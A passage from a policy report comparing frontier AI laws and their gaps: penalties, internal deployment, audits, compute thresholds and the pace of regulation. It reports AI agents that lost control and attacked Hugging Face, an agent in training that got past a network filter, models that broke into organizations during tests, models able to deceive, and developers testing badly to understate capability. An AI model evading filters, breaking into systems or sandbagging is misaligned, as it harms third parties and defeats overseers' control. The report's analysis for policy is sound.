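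SB 53's maximum penalty applies to each violation, so penalties could add up. Nolan reported that OpenAI's exposure over GPT-5.3-Codex could reach millions of dollars. But matching the largest European fine would take 600 violations at the maximum, and courts would be unlikely to impose the maximum every time because they must set each penalty according to the severity of the violation. If the law had required OpenAI to tell the state about all 80 of its reported losses of control, and OpenAI had disclosed none of them, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million, or about 35 hours of revenue. Most of those events probably did not meet the law's definition.

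Developers risk more than fines. A lawsuit can expose internal documents, and a finding that a company lied about safety could drive away hospitals, banks and governments. OpenAI changed its testing after the Hugging Face attack without a court order. It is hard to tell how much legal pressure contributed, since the company had already been embarrassed and had its own reasons to regain control of its agents.

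The largest gap is between the penalties and the harm the laws are meant to prevent. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.1 per cent of the $1 billion in damage that the law treats as catastrophic. In an investor filing quoted by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. No fine based on a developer's revenue could compensate for losses that large. For such risks, the power to make a company fix its testing before an accident is more useful than a larger fine afterwards, so the orders California has requested matter more than the $2,500 penalties.

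## What do the binding rules leave uncovered?

No jurisdiction in the table below requires government approval before a company trains a frontier model, and only Illinois requires regular independent audits. Most duties arise when a company releases a model, so regulators learn little about models that companies use only internally. Lawmakers left most of these gaps deliberately, usually to reduce industry opposition, spare small companies or keep the law flexible.

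| Safeguard | EU | California | New York | Illinois | US federal | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training or release | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Set safety standard | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Regular independent audit | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
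| Control of internal deployment | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Security of model weights | Required | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Power to halt a model | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Liability for harm | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Whistleblower protection | Required | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |

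"Partly" means a duty is vague, covers only some cases or depends on an official deciding to act. The table includes New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's, whose framework and audit duties begin a year later. It includes general laws only if lawmakers have extended them to AI or officials have used them to stop a model.

China's marks mostly reflect its control of content. Regulators review public chatbots before launch, and providers are legally responsible for what their services generate. The EU does not require regular audits, although signatories of the Code of Practice promise outside testing and the European Commission can send in its own experts.

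The states chose not to set safety standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that choice, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. Rapid change is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to omit a general duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, because courts can apply such a duty to new practices.

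### Models used inside the company

Companies often use their models in-house with fewer safeguards and more access than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's own tests.

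Suppose a large developer starts using a new model for research in January and releases it in September. California's Office of Emergency Services might receive a confidential summary of the risks in spring, or later if the company has chosen another reasonable schedule. The public would not see a transparency report until September. In the EU, the AI Office should know about the model before then, but the full Model Report is due only at release. The US federal government would learn only what the company chose to share, and China's rules for public services would not apply until the company offered the model to the public.

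The summaries that states receive also have limits. A company must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it sends no test data that would let officials check its conclusions. It must describe how it reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines that word. They give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable than it was in January, yet the company can treat each change as too small to report.

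It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. A recital of the Act treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers most internal use, since companies usually have to connect a model to other software before staff can work with it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question, and the Commission's guidance is narrower. Even on the broad reading, a developer that used its model only in the United States could argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

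California's legislature kept the summaries secret because it found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, according to AGORA's text of SB 53. Secrecy may also make companies more candid. But outside researchers cannot challenge a poor assessment they never see, so the state needs its own experts to review the assessments.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a stronger federal proposal introduced in September 2025, has a similar weakness. The bill would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but Kwon and Casper note that its ban on unapproved deployment would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. A company could use a dangerous model internally for years without triggering the ban.

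### Audits and the supply of auditors

Without audits, a regulator may discover a broken promise only by luck. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that California will rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of New York's law included audits, but the final law does not.

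The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The state also gets the redacted report.

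The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so a developer that failed to report an incident might still pass its audit. If the state finds a violation, the attorney general can seek up to $3 million, according to The X Radio, a local news outlet.

Few firms specialize in these audits because, before Illinois acted, no American law created steady demand for them. Auditors also lack an agreed standard. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts but much less so for AI safety. The people best able to judge a frontier model's safeguards often work for the developers or could earn more by joining them.

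There may still be enough auditors for what Illinois requires. Few companies exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so the state probably needs no more than about a dozen audits a year. An accounting firm could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, and the statute allows the firm to hire technical specialists. It is much harder to find people who can judge whether those tests would detect a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

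The shortage justified delaying audits, as California's draft did with its 2030 start date, but not dropping them. By dropping them, California and New York spared companies the cost and removed one source of industry opposition. A legislature could address the objections instead, as Illinois did. The X Radio reports that lawmakers there responded to concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications and protecting confidential information. The Illinois House then passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

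### Stolen weights and the power to halt a model

The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The three states require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights and to follow that description. A developer could comply by preparing for ordinary criminals but not for a foreign intelligence service. This approach lets companies update their protections as attacks change, but it also lets each company choose its own minimum, even though a theft could endanger people who have no say in that choice.

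No authority in the table has a clear power to stop a training run. The European Commission can have a model taken off the market, and regulators in China and South Korea can suspend a service. The US Commerce Department can use export law to restrict foreign access. The state frontier laws let attorneys general seek penalties but do not specifically empower them to halt a model.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down their own models. In June 2026, officials used an export law to order Anthropic to take two models offline. This weakens the argument that leaving out halting powers protects developers from arbitrary orders and makes investment less risky. A statute granting those powers could have set out what evidence officials needed and how the company could appeal.

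### Compensation and whistleblowers

None of the three state frontier laws gives injured people a new right to sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's and Illinois's acts expressly rule out such lawsuits, while California's has no equivalent clause. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

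Victims can still sue for negligence, but they must show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused their injury. This is difficult if a criminal combined the model's help with other tools. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred developers from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The EU has gone further by extending its product liability rules to software sold from 9 December 2026. Victims will have to prove that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

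Legislators excluded private lawsuits from the frontier laws, which gave companies a single enforcer, the attorney general, and protected them from weak claims. But nobody else can enforce these duties if the attorney general lacks the staff or the will.

New York also dropped whistleblower protections that had appeared in earlier drafts, so its regulator may hear less from inside companies. Illinois protects employees much as California does. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's channel as an advance on California's law. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

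### How a capable model can stay below a compute threshold

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", can produce a capable model that falls below the compute thresholds. Training compute, measured in operations, is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A teacher with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold. A student with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^24, a twentieth as much and below even the EU's threshold. The student will usually be weaker overall, but it may still have some of the teacher's dangerous skills.

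The result depends on which computation the law counts. SB 53 counts computation used for later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a student model trained from scratch is arguably a new model. The EU also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the teacher model generated all 10 trillion tokens, that would add 2 × 10^25 operations, and the student would exceed the EU threshold after all. New York's original RAISE Act covered some models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended definition does not mention distillation.

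Better algorithms have a similar effect, because a developer who needs less computation to build an equally dangerous model can have fewer duties. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, below the American threshold, and about 7 × 10^24 after three years, below the European one.

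The thresholds also don't count the computation spent when people use a model. Signatories to the EU's Code commit to reconsidering a model's risks if they greatly increase this computation, but only for models that are already covered.

Training compute can be an unreliable way to rank models by capability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. For GPT-5, OpenAI had put more effort into improving a smaller model after its initial training. A regulator that ranked the two by compute would have put GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Epoch relied on estimates because OpenAI does not publish the figures, and a regulator that cannot demand them would have to do the same.

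### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Epoch expected GPT-5 to be an exception and later models to use more computation again. That forecast supports the best argument for thresholds, which is that new dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the largest models. Smaller models may catch up a year or two later, but by then governments and companies have had time to study the danger and prepare defences. A threshold can give them that time without covering every capable model.

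A compute threshold also lets developers know before training whether a rule will cover their model. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Capability can't be measured before training. Both compute and capability are hard for outsiders to verify, but a developer could also make a model look less capable by testing it badly.

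There are three main alternatives:

- **Capability.** The government tests models and covers those with dangerous skills, as the classified federal benchmark of 2026 does for hacking. This is closest to the actual risk but comes late and requires skilled testers.
- **Spending.** The law covers companies that spend heavily on AI, as Anthropic's draft bill would. A company cannot escape by making one model more efficient, but a cheap and dangerous model from a small developer would remain outside.
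- **Reach.** The law covers models with many users. This suits harms that grow with use, but one user could be enough for a biological attack.

The EU's combination of a compute threshold and case-by-case designation seems better than either alone. California's threshold gives companies certainty, but a dangerous model below it could stay outside the law until legislators pass another bill.

### Developers below the revenue test

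A company that trains a frontier model but had less than $500 million in revenue the year before does not have to write a safety framework in California, New York or Illinois. A start-up could therefore train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything and still avoid most duties.

California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but its revenue test also spares small companies at the frontier. New York's original act defined large developers by compute, but amendments later substituted revenue, Morrison Foerster explains. The change made it easier to comply with both states' laws but linked New York's definition less closely to risk. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities, which protects science and probably matters little while universities cannot afford to train frontier models.

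Some well-known developers fall outside California's rules because they have not used enough computing power. Schwab and colleagues report that, according to published estimates, the French company Mistral AI has not reached 10^26 operations, so higher revenue would not make it a frontier developer in California.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that others can run and modify the model on their own machines. SB 53 counts this as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the weights. After that, most of the usual safeguards depend on whoever has a copy. Users can train the model further so that it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot monitor them or recall the copies. An EU order to withdraw the model would stop official downloads but not erase copies people already had.

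The person who removes the safeguards will usually have no duties under the California or EU rules either, because removing them takes far too little computation to make someone a frontier developer or a provider.

Lawmakers chose to regulate open-weight models without banning them. This lets independent researchers study the models closely and small companies build products without depending on a few suppliers. Those benefits are large for most models. But the case for requiring approval before release is strongest for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because publishing it cannot be undone.

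### Military and national security use

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea has a similar exemption. California, New York and Illinois exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, a company might not have to publish a transparency report on a model if a defence contract prohibited it from disclosing that model.

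Legislators deliberately excluded military and national security uses, which they had limited power to regulate. EU treaties leave national security to member states, and American states cannot regulate the federal government's military operations. The exemptions also keep weapons programmes and intelligence work secret. A general-purpose model that a company sells to both the public and an army is not automatically exempt, but its most dangerous uses may fall only under military rules that outsiders cannot inspect.

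## Is oversight too thin for the speed of deployment?

Oversight is thin, as critics say, but slow lawmaking is only part of the reason. SB 53 took effect about a year after Senator Wiener introduced it, which is quick for a legislature. The law gives outsiders no routine right to check what developers report, and passing it sooner would not have changed that. Delay matters more for stronger powers, such as the EU's fines and Illinois's audits, which take the longest to come into force.

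### The argument from speed

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. AI capabilities and deployment grow faster than governments can write and enforce laws.
2. Some of the possible harms cannot be undone, so a law that arrives afterwards is too late.
3. Developers have commercial reasons to move first, so they will not wait for the law.

If all three are true, governments need either rules in place before a dangerous capability appears or a way to slow development until the rules are ready.

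Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI is advancing faster than policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law. In June 2026 he judged that early policy responses were "at least a year out of step with AI's rapid progress". People have also adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer, and Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people now use leading systems every week.

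In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation, so this is best read as an informed fear. The premise that some harm is irreversible does not depend on it, since nobody can recall published model weights or reverse the deaths from a biological attack.

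The third premise appears in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They say every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI added that each gains by going as fast as it can, even if humanity would be better off with slower progress.

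Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two developers would both rather slow down together than race each other, but each would do best by racing while its rival slows and worst by slowing alone. Each is then better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and get an outcome neither wanted. A binding rule can solve the problem by slowing both at once.

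### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine model providers until August 2026, more than five years later. SB 53 went from introduction to enforcement in about 12 months. New York lawmakers introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect 22 months later, in January 2027. Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, at least 15 months after the state enacted it.

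The European delay had one benefit, which was that legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The 2021 proposal contained none, so if the EU had passed and enforced that draft within a year, the law would have missed frontier models.

Companies release models much more often than legislatures pass laws. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, about 11 weeks later, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months. A new version number does not necessarily mean a large gain, and Mowshowitz described early feedback on OpenAI's new models as unpromising. Still, at OpenAI's pace, a company could release four new versions in the year between the signing and enforcement of New York's law.

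### Three doublings in a year

METR's "time horizon" is a common measure of how fast capabilities grow. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take them two hours. Several estimates from 2026, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at about four months.

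At that rate, a 12-month delay spans three doublings, or a factor of eight. If the best model had a two-hour horizon when a governor signed a law, the best model available when the law took effect would have a 16-hour horizon.

| Rule | Became law | Enforceable from | Delay | Growth in time horizon, if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.7 times |
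| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 8 times |
| Illinois's audits | By September 2026 | January 2028 | At least 15 months | At least 13 times |
| EU fines for model providers | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months | 64 times |

These factors are very sensitive to the doubling time. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean about 17-fold growth over 12 months. Bengio and colleagues report slower growth, with the length of tasks that coding agents can complete reliably rising from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, a little more than a tripling.

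METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One model had reached that range by spring 2026, so the recent trend is uncertain.

The danger a model poses depends on its safeguards, who can use it and how well potential victims can defend themselves, as well as on its time horizon. An eightfold increase in time horizon therefore does not make a model eight times as dangerous.

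A duty to assess and reduce risks dates slowly because it applies to whatever models exist when it begins. Fixed numbers, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations, date much faster. The main problem with delaying a law is that developers release and use powerful models for months without any enforceable duty.

### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers who try to move faster face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

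Disclosure laws are meant to ease the dilemma. Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Amodei says Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 for this reason. In 2023 and 2024, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers.

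By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence was strong enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. He proposed compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Singer and colleagues also expect more rules, and write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

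Gathering evidence before making rules stricter is sensible, but California's SB 53 has two weaknesses. The state's first summaries of incidents are not due until 2027, and the individual reports are confidential. Most of what the public learned about dangerous AI agents in 2026 came from company announcements, victims and outside researchers. The law also does not specify what evidence should lead to stricter rules. A legislature could decide this in advance, for example by requiring outside testing for any developer that has twice lost control of a model.

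### The case for restraint

The evidence dilemma is also an argument for caution about regulating early, and Newsom made a version of it when he vetoed SB 1047. The EU's experience partly supports this argument, because it had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems when the necessary standards were not ready. But the EU changed the timetable before those rules took effect, which shows that an early mistake can be corrected.

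Another argument is that general law already applies to AI. California's case against OpenAI is good evidence for this, because the state is using older laws to seek stronger orders than SB 53's penalty section offers. But the state sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, and general law mostly deals with harm that has already happened. It gives developers less reason to look for dangerous capabilities before anyone has misused them.

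Critics of regulation also suspect that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Sincere people can still support rules that favour their own company, so a rule's effect matters more than its supporters' motives. The objection is weak against the current state laws, which spare smaller companies most duties. It would be stronger against compulsory testing if evaluators were scarce and the largest developers could outbid everyone else for them.

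The argument about foreign rivals has the most political influence. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Amodei partly shares Trump's concern and opposes any slowdown that would let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first.

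The longer a rule delays a model, the more it helps rivals. A year's pause by American companies alone could use up their lead of three to eight months over Chinese developers, but publishing a safety report delays a release very little. The risk of helping rivals is therefore a weak argument against most of the duties now in law.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether AI is changing society so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the building of applications and from adoption, and argue that each happens at its own speed. A developer might release a better model in a day. A software company then needs time to build a product for hospitals, and the hospitals need longer to test it and change how doctors work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the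 economy, as electricity did.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to accidents and attacks. It opposes drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligent AI, arguing that such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Some evidence supports the claim about slow adoption. In late 2025 the AI Safety Newsletter described a test that gave AI agents real paid projects in fields such as architecture and video game development. The best agent could fully automate only 2.5 per cent of them. Newer models would probably do better, but the result shows that agents can score well on narrower tests and still be unable to do most of the work in a broader one. Use is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but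 probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Slow adoption is a good reason not to rush rules on jobs or on AI in hospitals. It is less reassuring about the risks that frontier laws cover. A biological attack needs only one capable user, and the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released to anybody. Narayanan and Kapoor also present their forecast only as the median outcome. Rules against catastrophe have to cover outcomes much worse than the median, even unlikely ones.

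The two sides disagree mainly over powers to slow or stop development, and less over disclosure. Incident reports and published safety tests reduce uncertainty, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, and give regulators earlier warning, as the critics want.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but it did not ask for a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to slow down to give "enough time for society to harden around these new capability levels", according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

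Amodei went further in his September essay and called for slower progress in capabilities. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models at the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so they revealed little about how later systems might go wrong. Current models do both, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them would greatly reduce the danger.

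Amodei's plan begins with "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company with employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, as well as what its finished models can do. This could help with the prisoner's dilemma, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can verify that its rivals have too. The next steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support. Antitrust law is one likely obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

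Amodei proposed turning these ideas into law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. His outline combines risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators with limits on how quickly AI can improve itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), one option is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A 90-day wait would equal the smallest estimate of the American lead over China.

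Some critics consider this too weak. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts doubt it would stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's possible benefits.

### What the events of 2026 show about speed

Some companies slowed down without a law requiring it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September, an agent in training got past a network filter, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI said it would pause most training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November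 to January and moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

These decisions count against the strongest form of the third premise, that no company can slow down alone. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of its September announcement. OpenAI also had a direct interest in regaining control of agents that could expose it to lawsuits. Whether a company would pause long enough to lose its lead is still unknown. Each company chose when to pause and resume. However, Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who could make future pauses easier to verify.

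Late disclosure supports the critics more clearly. OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until days after it began, and California says the company lost control of agents more often than it had told the public. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models at three organizations during tests dating back to April. A shorter reporting deadline might not have helped in either case, because deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. Requiring companies to monitor their agents closely, with outside checks on that monitoring, would address the problem more directly. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine companies' disclosure of safety incidents when they take control of Congress.

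State legislatures moved faster than the first premise suggests. New York and Illinois both enacted similar laws within about a year of SB 53's signing. They could move quickly because they had SB 53 to copy and most of its duties were mild. Illinois's audit requirement, the most demanding addition, also has the longest delay before it takes effect.

The federal government acted fastest, using a power it already had. Its June export order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for weeks, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. But according to Mowshowitz's *AI #173* (2026), the technique that alarmed officials amounted to asking Fable to fix code, which also revealed where the code was vulnerable. He argued that Anthropic could not prevent this without removing much of the model's ability to write secure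 software. If he is right, officials acted quickly but demanded an impossible repair, which they could have learned from a technical review before issuing the order.
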